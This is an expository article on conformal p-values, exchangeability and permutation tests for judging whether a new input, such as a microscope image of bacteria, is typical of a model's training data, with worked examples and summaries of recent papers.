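# Nonconformity scores and permutation tests for judging whether a new case is typical of a training set

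## What a test of typicality asks

A test of typicality is a statistical test of whether a new case could plausibly have come from the same source as a set of earlier cases. In machine learning, the earlier cases are usually data of the kind a model was trained on. The test is useful because a trained model gives an output for any input in the right format, even one very unlike its training data. Two related methods, permutation tests from statistics and conformal prediction from machine learning, provide such tests. Both can use a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the stranger a case looks compared with a set of data. The test checks where the new case's score falls among the scores of other cases.

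### Why confidence does not settle it

*Hypothesis-Driven Deep Learning for Out of Distribution Detection* (Jayawardana, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that classify bacteria from microscope images of single cells. The images covered five species, but some of the networks were trained on only three: *Acinetobacter baumannii*, *Escherichia coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. One of these networks classified 99.3% of test images correctly. If it is given an image of *Staphylococcus aureus*, however, it will assign the cell to one of those three species, because it has no output for any other. A hospital laboratory would often have this problem, since nobody can collect training images of every species a patient might carry.

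The laboratory can't rely on the network's confidence to judge whether a cell is typical, because a cell that resembles none of the three species can still get a very confident label if it resembles one of them much more than the other two. Confidence is usually measured with the softmax function, which turns the network's raw score for each species into a share of 100%. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 give the first species about 99%, and so do raw scores of −4, −9 and −10. Jayawardana and colleagues expected low raw scores for the species they left out, but some were high.

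Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that using confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs answers the wrong question, and that no small fix will solve this. Confidence measures how sure the model is about which known label to assign, not whether any known label applies. A classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of the two. They tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and set the confidence threshold so that 95% of ImageNet pictures passed. On average, more than 60% of pictures from outside the training distribution passed too. The opposite error also occurs, because ImageNet photographs that show several objects get low confidence even though they come from the training distribution.

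### The null hypothesis, and what "exchangeable" means

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the dull explanation that the data might force one to give up. Here the dull explanation is that the new case is nothing special. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state it as follows: the new case is an independent draw from the same distribution as the reference cases, which are the cases it is compared with. A weaker hypothesis is enough for the test to work, namely that the new case and the reference cases are exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define cases $Z_1, \ldots, Z_n$ as exchangeable if, for every permutation $\sigma$ of the positions,

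$$(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) \text{ has the same joint distribution as } (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(n)}).$$

In words, every order of the same cases is equally probable.

Suppose there are two reference images and one new image, and their nonconformity scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in some order. The scores can be assigned to the images in six ways, and under the null hypothesis all six are equally likely. The new image gets the 0.9 in two of them, so a typical new image will have the highest score one time in three, and that result is weak evidence that the image is atypical. With 99 reference images, a typical new image will have the highest score only one time in a hundred, so the same result is much stronger evidence.

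Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws are not always independent. For example, a box holds three slides, each of a different strain, and a technician takes them out in random order. All six orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because the first two slides determine the third. If the technician put each slide back before drawing again, the draws would be independent, and all three strains would appear in only 6 of the 27 equally likely sequences.

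A more practical example is a laboratory that picks one microscope at random and takes every image on it, including the new one. The images are dependent because they share that microscope's tint and blur, but they are still exchangeable because their joint distribution is the same in any order. Exchangeability fails if the lamp dims through the day and the new image is always taken last. It also fails if the new image comes from a different microscope. The test may well flag an ordinary *E. coli* in that case, and it would be correct to reject the null hypothesis, but the reason would be the change of microscope and not the species.

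For infinite sequences, assuming exchangeability is nearly the same as assuming independent, identically distributed data. De Finetti's theorem shows that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent, identically distributed ones. Real data sets are finite, however, and for them the two assumptions can differ greatly. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (Vovk, 2025) gives the example of a random shuffle of the numbers 1 to *N*, which is exchangeable even though independent draws would almost never produce every number exactly once. A test that relies on exchangeability alone cannot flag such a sequence. Vovk thinks the difference may matter for detecting anomalies, though it makes little difference in ordinary classification.

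### P-value, false alarms and power

The conformal p-value is the share of cases, including the new one, whose nonconformity score is at least as high as the new case's. In the three-image example, a new image with a score of 0.9 has a p-value of 1/3. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that the p-value is at or below any threshold fixed in advance is at most that threshold. If a laboratory calls cases with p-values of 0.05 or less *atypical*, its false-alarm rate (the probability that a case from the training distribution gets that verdict) is therefore at most 5%.

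Power is the probability that the test flags a case drawn from some other given distribution. In these terms, the ImageNet result above is a false-alarm rate of 5% with an average power below 40%. A test's power depends on which other distribution the case comes from. For example, a blank frame is easier to flag than a rod-shaped cell of a closely related species.

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one. A score from a random number generator keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% but has only 5% power to detect any kind of atypical case. Someone who uses softmax confidence as the score in a conformal test will get valid p-values but the same poor detection that Li and colleagues measured.

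The probability that an image is familiar depends on how often foreign species turn up and how their images score. The p-value uses neither, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean a 3% chance that the image is familiar. A p-value of 0.6 doesn't establish that the image is familiar either, because the image may be foreign in a way the score doesn't measure.

"Atypical" differs from "out-of-distribution", which describes a case that did not come from the training distribution, whether or not a test detects it. Li and colleagues make a related distinction, noting that an anomaly may come from a sparse region of the training distribution itself. For a training set of *E. coli* cells, an *E. coli* cell in an unusual stage of division could be atypical without being out-of-distribution. An *S. aureus* cell that the test fails to flag is out-of-distribution but not atypical.

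### The training set and the distribution behind it

The training set is a finite list of images, and the distribution is whatever process produced them, including the strains, the way the laboratory grew them and the microscope. A test of typicality assesses whether that process could plausibly have produced a new *E. coli* image. No new image will be on the list, so its absence is not evidence that it is atypical.

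Nobody can inspect the process directly, so the test has to use a sample from it. The training images are usually a bad sample because they shaped the score and the new image didn't, which breaks the symmetry between them. Suppose the nonconformity score is the distance from an image to the nearest training image. Every training image then scores zero, since it is its own nearest neighbour, and almost any new image scores higher. The p-value would be the smallest possible even for a flawless *E. coli*. Neural networks have a milder form of the same problem, because they are trained to fit those particular images.

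Using cases held out from training restores the symmetry between the reference cases and the new case. The network was not trained on the held-out images or the new image, so under the null hypothesis nothing in how they are scored distinguishes them. Bates and colleagues split their clean data, using one part to fit the score and the other as reference cases, which papers on conformal methods call the calibration set. Fitting the score on all the cases, including the new one, also restores the symmetry, but it generally means refitting for every new case.

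### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Is this input all right?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can disagree.

A typicality test can be used to judge a single case or a group of cases taken together, and the results can differ. If 20 images from one patient each have a p-value of 0.4, no single image is suspicious, but each is stranger than the median reference image. With a large reference set, the chance of this happening for all 20 images if they were typical is about one in a million, so the group is clearly odd. Conversely, a single *S. aureus* among a hundred *E. coli* may stand out when tested alone but barely shift a group average. Jayawardana and colleagues tested groups of 100 images at a time, so their results apply to samples of bacteria, not to individual cells.

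The remaining question is whether the model's answer is correct. Users mostly care about this question, but no typicality test addresses it directly. When Jayawardana and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the other two species, *Bacillus subtilis* and *S. aureus*, it classified 76.6% of test images correctly. The nearly a quarter it got wrong came from its own training distribution, so most of them would have to pass any typicality test with a low false-alarm rate.

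Models can give correct answers for atypical inputs too. Li and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where the images change but the correct label does not (for example, when they come from another hospital's scanner), from semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class that was absent from the training data. A good model may still classify images correctly under covariate shift, but it cannot do so under semantic shift because the correct label is not among its possible outputs.

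### Where the tests come from

In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), the statistician Ronald Fisher described a lady who claimed she could taste whether the tea or the milk had gone into the cup first. The University of Toronto's *Permutation and Randomization Tests* describes how she was given eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, and a guesser is equally likely to pick any of them, so a perfect score has a p-value of 1/70, or about 0.014. This calculation relies only on the random order and doesn't assume a bell curve.

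Fisher thought that physical randomization was necessary for any significance test to be valid. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit E. J. G. Pitman with formalizing the permutation test for arbitrary distributions in 1937, and Hemerik (2023), in *On the term “randomization test”*, traces the name "permutation test" to 1952. In 1953, George Box and a co-author pointed out that the method does not need a randomized experiment, so long as the observations are exchangeable, meaning that rearranging them leaves their likelihood unchanged. The bacteria classifier depends on exchangeability because no experimenter shuffles the new image in among the reference images. Fisher could arrange a random order, but exchangeability here is an assumption about how the images came about, and it can be false.

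The idea of typicality has a separate origin in Moscow, which Vovk recounts partly from memory. In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov wanted to define what it means for a finite string of zeros and ones to look like the result of repeated independent trials. Under his definition, a string is typical if its complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that prints it, is close to the maximum for strings with the same length and number of ones. A long string of the form 010101… is not typical, because a very short program prints it. Vovk became Kolmogorov's student in 1980 and argued in his first journal paper that this definition captures exchangeability rather than independence. The definition was also of no practical use, because its results hold only up to unspecified constants.

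Conformal prediction grew out of an attempt to make the idea computable. Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik began discussing it at Royal Holloway, University of London, in the summer of 1996. Vovk says the first public announcement was perhaps Gammerman's inaugural lecture of December 1997, now online as *Machine Learning* (2025). Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published the method in 1998 in the paper *Learning by Transduction* (online 2013).

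Gammerman and colleagues tried each of two possible labels on the new case and refitted a support-vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a small subset of the data, the support vectors. If 4% of the cases are support vectors, the new case has a 4% chance of being one under the null hypothesis. If it is a support vector under both labels, neither label makes the data plausible. They measured this with a quantity they called "possibility", and reported that predictions were typically very poor when it was low. The general version, with graded scores, followed in 1999.

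Anomaly detection makes the same comparison without the label. *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025) credits the method to Rikard Laxhammar (2014) and its inductive version, which fixes the score before the new case arrives, to Laxhammar and Göran Falkman (2015). Both works dealt with trajectories. Bates and colleagues later studied how p-values become dependent when many new cases share one set of reference cases.

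## Computing a p-value for one new case

To compute a conformal p-value, one needs a nonconformity score for the new case and one for each reference case. With reference scores $S_1, \ldots, S_n$ and a new score $S_{n+1}$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1},$$

where # means "the number of". The 1 in the numerator and the 1 in the denominator both count the new case itself. Without them, a new case that outscored every reference case would get a p-value of zero. A p-value of zero should never happen to a typical case, but with nine reference cases it would happen to one typical case in ten. Some papers, including Bates and colleagues, use scores for which low means strange, so they count the reference scores at or below the new one instead.

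The scores can come from a split or a full procedure. A split procedure uses one part of the data to define the score and another part to make the comparison. A full procedure scores all the cases together, including the new one.

### The split procedure

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the split procedure for data without labels. It has five steps:

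1. Divide the available cases at random into a training part and a reference part.
2. Fit the score on the training part only.
3. Compute the score of every reference case.
4. Compute the score of the new case with the same function.
5. Count the reference scores that are at least as high as the new one, and apply the formula.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 images of *E. coli*, fits a score on 901 of them and keeps 99 as reference cases. Three of the 99 reference images score at least as high as a new image. The new image's p-value is (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04, so it counts as atypical at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.01. If two more reference images had scored that high, the p-value would have been 0.06 and the new image would not have counted as atypical at either threshold.

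The split procedure takes little computation. The laboratory fits the score once, then evaluates it for each later image and finds where the result falls in a sorted list. If a model is already in use, the laboratory can skip the fitting and start at step 3, provided it has reference images that were not used in training.

The 99 reference images can't be used to improve the score, and their number limits how small a p-value can get. Lee, Popov and Ren (2025) point out in *Full conformal novelty detection* that the result also depends on a random split. A second split of the same 1,000 images may give a different verdict on the same new image, and a user who wants a particular verdict could keep splitting until they get it.

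### The full procedure

The full procedure needs no split:

1. Add the new case to the $n$ earlier cases.
2. Fit the score on all $n+1$ cases together, or fit it separately for each case on the $n$ others.
3. Compute all $n+1$ scores.
4. Apply the formula, with the $n$ earlier cases as reference cases.

For example, suppose the nine reference values are the whole numbers from 2 to 10, and the new value is 14. The score is the distance to the nearest other value. Each reference value has a neighbour at distance 1, so all nine score 1. The nearest value to 14 is 10, so 14 scores 4. No reference score is that high, so the p-value is (1 + 0)/(9 + 1) = 0.1. This is the lowest p-value possible with nine reference cases, and a new value of 14,000 would get the same p-value.

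A new case can change the scores of the others. If the new value is 6.5 instead of 14, the scores of 6 and 7 drop from 1 to 0.5, because each now has a closer neighbour. The laboratory therefore has to redo the scoring for every new case. That takes no time with ten numbers, but it can take a great deal with neural networks. To test 200 new images against 1,000 earlier ones, the split procedure needs one training run. The full procedure needs 200 if it fits one network per new image, and 200,200 if it scores each image with a network trained on all the others. (When the score also depends on a label, each possible label needs its own fit as well.)

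The full procedure uses every case both to fit the score and to make the comparison. If a laboratory has 198 images and splits them in half, it fits the score on 99, compares the new image with the other 99, and can't get a p-value below 0.01. With the full procedure, it fits the score on all 198 and the new one, and the p-value can go down to 1/199, or about 0.005. Lee and colleagues tried a method of this kind on synthetic data and on a collection of regular and malicious prompts for language models. It had more power than existing methods, even with few reference cases.

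Cross-conformal methods are a compromise between the two procedures. The user divides the data into, say, ten parts and fits the score ten times, leaving out a different part each time and scoring the cases in it. Every case then has a score from a fit that excluded it, so every case can serve as a reference case. Hennhöfer and colleagues include several such methods in their software, but warn that the guarantees vary by method and don't match the exact guarantee of the split procedure.

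### Why the false-alarm rate stays within the threshold

Both procedures have the same guarantee. If the new case and the reference cases are exchangeable, then for every threshold $\alpha$ fixed in advance,

$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha.$$

If the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from first to last. The p-value is the new score's rank, counted from the highest score, divided by $n+1$. With 99 reference cases, the p-value is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Five of these hundred values are at or below 0.05, so the false-alarm rate at that threshold is exactly 5%.

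Sornwanee (2026), in *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure*, gives a short proof that also covers ties. Give every case its own p-value, as if it were the new one:

$$p_i = \frac{\#\{j \le n+1 : S_j \ge S_i\}}{n+1}.$$

Let $k$ be the largest whole number that does not exceed $\alpha(n+1)$. A case has $p_i \le \alpha$ only if at most $k$ scores, its own included, are at least as high as its own. No more than $k$ cases can meet this condition. To see why, take all the cases that do and pick the one with the lowest score. All the others in the group score at least as high, so the group can have at most $k$ members. By exchangeability, every case has the same probability of being in the group. For the new case, this probability is the expected size of the group divided by $n+1$, so

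$$P(p_{n+1} \le \alpha) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

When there are no ties, the proof also gives the exact false-alarm rate, $k/(n+1)$. With 50 reference cases and a threshold of 0.05, $k$ is 2 and the rate is 2/51, or 3.9%. These rates are averages over all the reference sets the laboratory might have drawn, so the rate for the set it has may be higher or lower.

The proof assumes that the scores are exchangeable, whereas the null hypothesis concerns the cases. In the split procedure, exchangeable cases give exchangeable scores because the laboratory applies one fixed function to every reference case and to the new case. The training part can come from another source, as long as it is independent of the reference cases and the new case.

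### Why the score must treat all cases alike

In the full procedure, the score depends on the same cases that it scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore warn against fitting a model on the $n$ earlier cases alone and then comparing their scores with the new case's. The new case would look stranger than it is because the model was not fitted to it, as happened with the distance to the nearest training image.

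Even a very simple model has this problem. Suppose there are two earlier values, the model is their average, and a value's score is its distance from that average. The two earlier values have equal scores, so a new value scores higher than both whenever it falls outside the interval between them. If all three values are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the middle one, so the new value falls outside two times in three. Its p-value is then 1/3, so a threshold of 1/3 has a false-alarm rate of 2/3. The full procedure instead averages all three values. Each value is then equally likely to be the farthest from the average, so the false-alarm rate is 1/3, which matches the threshold.

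The problem shrinks as the data grow if the model is just an average. A new value's expected squared distance from the average of $n$ earlier values is $(n+1)/(n-1)$ times that of an earlier value, which is 3 times with two earlier values but only 1.02 times with a hundred. A neural network can have enough parameters to fit each training image closely, so a large training set may not remove the problem.

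The fit must include the new case, and the score must not depend on the order of the data. Suppose the score is the distance from whichever case comes first in the list, and the new case always comes last. The first case then always scores zero, so with two earlier cases, the new case gets a p-value of 1/3 whenever it scores higher than the second. A typical new case does this half the time, so the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 1/3 is 1/2.

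The symmetry condition rules this out. Write $s(z; z_1, \ldots, z_{n+1})$ for the score of case $z$ when the function uses the data $z_1, \ldots, z_{n+1}$. For every permutation $\sigma$ of the data, the score must satisfy

$$s(z; z_1, \ldots, z_{n+1}) = s(z; z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, z_{\sigma(n+1)}).$$

If the scoring rule doesn't depend on the order of the cases, swapping two cases just swaps their scores, so exchangeable cases have exchangeable scores. The distance to the nearest other value meets this condition. So does any score from the split procedure, because its scoring rule is built without the reference cases or the new case. For this reason, Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the split procedure as a special case of the full one.

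### The same p-value from a permutation test

A permutation test compares a statistic's observed value with its values when the data are reordered. To test a new case this way, we put it after the $n$ training cases and use the nonconformity score of the last case in the list as the statistic. The permutation p-value is the share of all $(n+1)!$ orderings in which the statistic is at least as high as in the actual order.

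If the score meets the symmetry condition, this share equals the conformal p-value. Reordering the list leaves each case's score unchanged, so the statistic depends only on which case comes last. Each case comes last in $n!$ orderings, because the other $n$ cases can take any order in front of it. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore obtain

$$p_{\text{perm}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \frac{n! \cdot \mathbf{1}\{S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{(n+1)!} = \frac{\#\{i \le n+1 : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1} = p,$$

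where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. In the example with 14, there are 10! = 3,628,800 orderings. The statistic reaches 4 only in the 9! = 362,880 orderings that put 14 last, which is a tenth of them.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that the permutation test gives a valid p-value for any statistic, even one that depends on the order of the data. Symmetry reduces the number of comparisons from $(n+1)!$, one for each ordering of the data, to $n+1$.

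The short formula and the permutation test can give different p-values for the faulty score from above, the distance from the first case. Suppose the values are 2, 1 and 4 in that order, with 4 as the new one. The scores are 0, 1 and 2, so the short formula gives 1/3. Across the six possible orderings, the distance between the first and last values is 1 twice, 2 twice and 3 twice. Four of the six distances are at least the observed 2, so the permutation p-value is 2/3.

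If a network's training depends on the order of the data, a complete test with ten cases would take over 3.6 million training runs, one for each ordering. The user can draw $M$ random orderings instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the p-value stays valid if the user counts the orderings whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one, adds 1, and divides by $M + 1$.

A low p-value from an order-dependent statistic may have nothing to do with the new case. With the dimming microscope lamp, for example, a statistic that measures the downward trend in brightness could give ten images a p-value of about one in 3.6 million, even if the last image is no more unusual than the first.

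### The lowest possible p-value

A conformal p-value can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, because the count always includes the new case. To call any case atypical, a laboratory therefore needs at least 19 reference cases for a threshold of 0.05, 99 for 0.01 and 999 for 0.001. In the example with nine reference values, the lowest possible p-value is 0.1, so at a threshold of 0.05 both the false-alarm rate and the power against any alternative are zero.

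The floor can be lower if the cases are independent and identically distributed and not merely exchangeable. Vovk (2025), in *Inductive randomness predictors*, constructs such a test for the split procedure. The user fixes a cutoff before seeing the reference scores, and then checks whether the new score is above it and all $n$ reference scores are below it. If each score has probability $q$ of being above the cutoff, the probability of this event is $q(1-q)^n$. It is largest when $q = 1/(n+1)$, so whatever $q$ is, the probability is at most

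$$\frac{n^n}{(n+1)^{n+1}} \approx \frac{0.37}{n}.$$

The user can report this bound as the p-value whenever the event occurs. The bound is 0.039 with nine reference scores, which is low enough for a threshold of 0.05, and 0.0037 with 99. Exchangeability alone can't justify these values. Suppose exactly one of ten scores is always above the cutoff and its position is random. The scores are exchangeable, but the new score is the one above the cutoff with probability 0.1, which is higher than 0.039.

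In all other situations, Vovk's test uses the ordinary conformal p-value. Its p-value is therefore never higher than the conformal one and sometimes lower, so the split conformal test is "inadmissible" in the decision-theoretic sense. Vovk finds this word too harsh because the gain occurs only around a cutoff that the user picks arbitrarily. He leaves open whether any test of this kind is clearly more useful in practice.

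Another way to get a p-value below the floor is to fit a smooth curve to the reference scores and compute the p-value from its tail. Hennhöfer and colleagues offer this option in their software, and it can give arbitrarily small p-values. However, it has no finite-sample guarantee, because the tail beyond the highest reference score is a guess about unseen data.

### Ties

The formula counts a reference score equal to the new one as if it were higher. This makes the p-value larger, so ties can only lower the false-alarm rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate at threshold $\alpha$ is at least $\alpha - 1/(n+1)$ minus the probability that the new score ties with another. With 99 reference cases and no ties, the rate is within one percentage point of the threshold.

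With many ties, the test can lose most of its power. If the new value in the earlier example is 11, its distance to 10 is 1, so it ties with all nine reference values and its p-value is 1. A new value of 11.5 scores 1.5, higher than all nine, so its p-value is 0.1. These are the only two p-values possible for a new value above 10.

Random tie-breaking removes the loss on average. The user draws a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and computes

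$$p_U = \frac{\#\{i \le n+1 : S_i > S_{n+1}\} + U \cdot \#\{i \le n+1 : S_i = S_{n+1}\}}{n+1}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, $p_U$ is exactly uniform between 0 and 1, so the false-alarm rate equals the threshold for any number of reference cases. This is because the interval from 0 to 1 can be cut into $n+1$ equal pieces, one for each case, with the highest scores at the left and cases with equal scores side by side in a block. The new case is equally likely to have any of the pieces, so its probability of being in a given block equals the block's width. $p_U$ is then a uniformly random point in that block, determined by $U$.

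The drawback is that the verdict now depends partly on chance. For the new value 11, all ten scores are equal and $p_U$ is just $U$, a random number unrelated to the data. For 14, $p_U$ is uniform between 0 and 0.1, so at a threshold of 0.05 the laboratory would call it atypical half the time and could get the opposite answer by running the test again. That is hard to defend when someone has to act on a single case. Random tie-breaking makes more sense when a later calculation needs exactly uniform p-values.

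### When training is random

Neural networks seldom meet the symmetry condition exactly. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, so two runs on the same list give different scores. Sornwanee showed that, when each case is scored by its own fit, the condition cannot be relaxed to require only that reordering the data leaves the probability distribution of each score unchanged. Four earlier papers had claimed that it can, three of them in a footnote.

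The simplest counterexample has two reference cases and one new case. The computer draws two independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Both reference cases get the first number as their score, and the new case gets the second. All three scores have the same distribution, which doesn't depend on the data or their order, so the relaxed condition holds. But the new score is higher than the other two half the time. When it is, the p-value is 1/3, so a threshold of 1/3 has a false-alarm rate of 1/2.

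Unlike the previous example, Sornwanee's main counterexample doesn't give the new case a random number of its own. It uses the same training rule and the same random seed (the number that fixes all the random choices in a run) for every fit. The score depends on the seed and on whichever case is second in the training list. Leaving out case 1 gives the list 2, 3, and leaving out case 2 gives the list 1, 3. Case 3 is second in both lists, so the two reference cases get the same score. Leaving out the new case, case 3, gives the list 1, 2, so its score is different. The false-alarm rate is again 1/2.

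The relaxed condition fails because it constrains each score separately, while the p-value depends on how the scores compare. Sornwanee proves that adding conditional independence is enough. This means that, once the value of some shared random element is fixed, the scores of the different cases are independent and reordering the data doesn't change any score's distribution. For example, all the networks may start from the same random weights, as long as each fit then draws its own random order for going through the data. Fully independent fits also qualify. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

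Reusing one seed for every fit, as people often do for reproducibility, can therefore be risky if the seed decides which position in the list training visits first, because different cases occupy that position in different fits. It is safe if training gives the same result in any order, for example when every step uses the whole data set.

The problem doesn't arise if the laboratory trains a single network on all the cases, including the new one, and scores every case with it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that invariance in distribution is enough here, provided it holds for all the scores jointly. The problem doesn't arise in the split procedure either, because training ends before the comparison starts. Some models also give random outputs after training, as language models often do, but this is harmless if the model makes a fresh, independent draw for each case.

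## Choosing the cases to compare with

A conformal p-value compares the new case only with the reference cases, so the choice of reference cases determines the null hypothesis. If a laboratory takes its reference images from one hospital, a low p-value means that the new image would be unusual at that hospital, though it might be ordinary at another.

The reference cases should be held out from training, for the reasons given earlier, and they should come from the conditions under which the model works now. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 held-out images from an old microscope and 150 from its replacement, and that everything photographed on the new microscope scores higher than everything from the old one. If only the old images serve as reference cases, the test flags every new image. Pooling all 2,150 helps surprisingly little. At a threshold of 0.05, an image is atypical if it ranks among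 the top 107 scores, and a typical new image competes for those places with only 150 others, so the false-alarm rate is 107/151, or 71%. With the 150 recent images alone the rate is back below 5%, but the p-value can't fall below 1/151. (A later section covers how many reference cases a threshold needs.)

### The pool or the subgroup

A similar problem arises when the reference cases are recent but of several kinds. The invented scores below are for 99 reference images of *E. coli*, of which 59 show a single cell and 40 show a clump. Clumps tend to score high. A new image shows a single cell and scores exactly 6.

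| Score | Single cells | Clumps | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| 2 to below 4 | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| 4 to below 6 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| p-value for a score of 6 | 1/60 = 0.017 | 25/41 = 0.61 | 25/100 = 0.25 |

The new image is atypical of single cells at a threshold of 0.05, but it is typical of the pool because the pool also includes clumps.

Pooling also spreads the false alarms unevenly. If the top 5% of scores all belong to clumps, and clumps make up 40% of typical images, the pooled test flags 12.5% of typical clumps and no typical single cells. The 5% guarantee still holds because it applies to both kinds combined.

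To test within groups, the laboratory counts only the reference cases from the new case's own group $g$, of which there are $n_g$:

$$p_g = \frac{1 + \#\{i \text{ in group } g : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{n_g+1}.$$

If the new case is exchangeable with the reference cases in its group, the earlier proof applies within that group, so the false-alarm rate in each group is at most the threshold. The laboratory has to know the new case's group when it runs the test. The model's predicted class can also define the groups, as a later section explains. The laboratory also has to choose the groups in advance, because if it computes both the pooled and the group p-value and reports the lower one, the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.05 can be as high as 10%. Narrow groups have fewer reference cases, which raises the lowest possible p-value. With 40 reference clumps, no clump can get a p-value below 1/41.

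Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, apply this idea to object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a photograph and assign each box a class. Detectors have the same weakness as the bacteria classifier, and one of theirs labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. Their score is the distance between the network's internal description of a box and the nearest class average. Even for familiar objects, that distance varies with the size of the box and whether it touches the edge of the photograph. They therefore group boxes by four sizes and by whether they touch the edge, and compare each box only with others in its group. In this comparison, the giraffe's box has a p-value of 0.002.

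They tested the method on detectors trained on two collections, PASCAL-VOC (everyday photographs) and BDD100K (driving scenes). The table shows the range of false-alarm rates across groups at a threshold of 5%, and the power to detect unknown objects when 5% of all familiar boxes are flagged.

| Reference boxes | PASCAL-VOC: false alarms | PASCAL-VOC: power | BDD100K: false alarms | BDD100K: power |
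|---|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes | 0.05–20.1% | 20% | 0–36.6% | 61% |
| Same size | 2.5–6.3% | 59% | 3.4–36.2% | 81% |
| Same size and edge contact | 0.8–7.4% | 59% | 2.6–5.3% | 78% |

On BDD100K, grouping cases by size alone raised power but left one group with a false-alarm rate of 36%. Grouping by edge contact as well fixed this but slightly reduced power.

Some rates still exceed 5%, possibly because the reference boxes come from photographs used to train the detector. Lee, Park and Kang acknowledge that such boxes need not be exchangeable with new ones, so they prove a bound that does not assume exchangeability. The false-alarm rate exceeds the threshold by at most the largest gap between the score distributions of the reference boxes and typical new boxes in the tail of strange scores. On validation images, this gap was 21 to 49 percentage points in the worst group with pooled reference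 boxes, and at most 5.2 points within groups. For this score, pooling widened the gap far more than reusing training images did. Reusing training images would have a larger effect on a score that follows them more closely, such as the distance to the nearest one.

### Outliers among the reference cases

So far we have assumed that every reference case is labeled correctly, which is rarely true of large collections. Suppose 3 of a laboratory's 99 *E. coli* reference images actually show *S. aureus*, and that every *S. aureus* image scores higher than every *E. coli* image. At a threshold of 0.02, a new image is judged atypical if at most one reference image scores as high as it does. The three mislabeled images all score higher than any new *E. coli* image, so the false-alarm rate drops from 2% to zero. Power also drops, from 100% to 50%, because a new *S. aureus* image is now detected only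 if it ranks first or second among four *S. aureus* images, itself and the three mislabeled ones.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version. With $n_0$ genuine reference cases and $n_1$ outliers among them, a typical new case satisfies

$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\left(1 - \alpha - E[F_1]\right),$$

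where $F_1$ is the share of those outliers that score at or below the test's cutoff. If this share is below $1-\alpha$ on average, as it will be when outliers tend to score high, contamination lowers the false-alarm rate.

Outliers that score low have the opposite effect. If 10 of the 99 reference images are blank frames with a score of zero, they only fill the bottom of the ranking. At a threshold of 0.05, a typical new image is then flagged if it ranks in the top 5 of 90 genuine images instead of the top 5 of 100, so the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 5.6%. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) adds that the protection against false alarms can also fail when outliers enter the data used to train the score. A score fitted to *S. aureus* may no longer rank it as strange. When Bashari and colleagues contaminated their training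 data at the same rate as their reference data, false alarms stayed below the target, but the score became worse at distinguishing outliers from typical cases.

Deleting the reference cases with the highest scores removes outliers, but it also removes genuine cases that look strange, which keep the false-alarm rate down. Bashari and colleagues instead have an expert label the 50 highest-scoring reference cases, then remove only the confirmed outliers. They compared the options on three tabular data sets and six image data sets, with 100 random splits of each. The table below gives the averages for the image data at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Each cell gives the results when 1%, 3% and 5% of the reference cases were outliers, and power is relative to leaving the reference set unchanged.

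| Treatment of the reference set | False-alarm rate | Relative power |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.4% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Highest scores deleted unchecked | 1.7%, 2.7%, 3.6% | 1.66, 2.79, 4.16 |
| 50 highest labelled, confirmed outliers removed | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 1.17, 1.52, 1.79 |
| 50 random cases labelled, only genuine ones kept | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every outlier removed (not feasible in practice) | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.9% | 1.17, 1.55, 1.96 |

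Deleting cases without checking them looks powerful only because it exceeds the false-alarm limit. The 50 random cases are useless at this threshold because they can't give a p-value below 1/51. Labelling the suspicious cases worked almost as well as a perfect clean-up, except at 5% contamination, where 50 labels were too few to find all the outliers.

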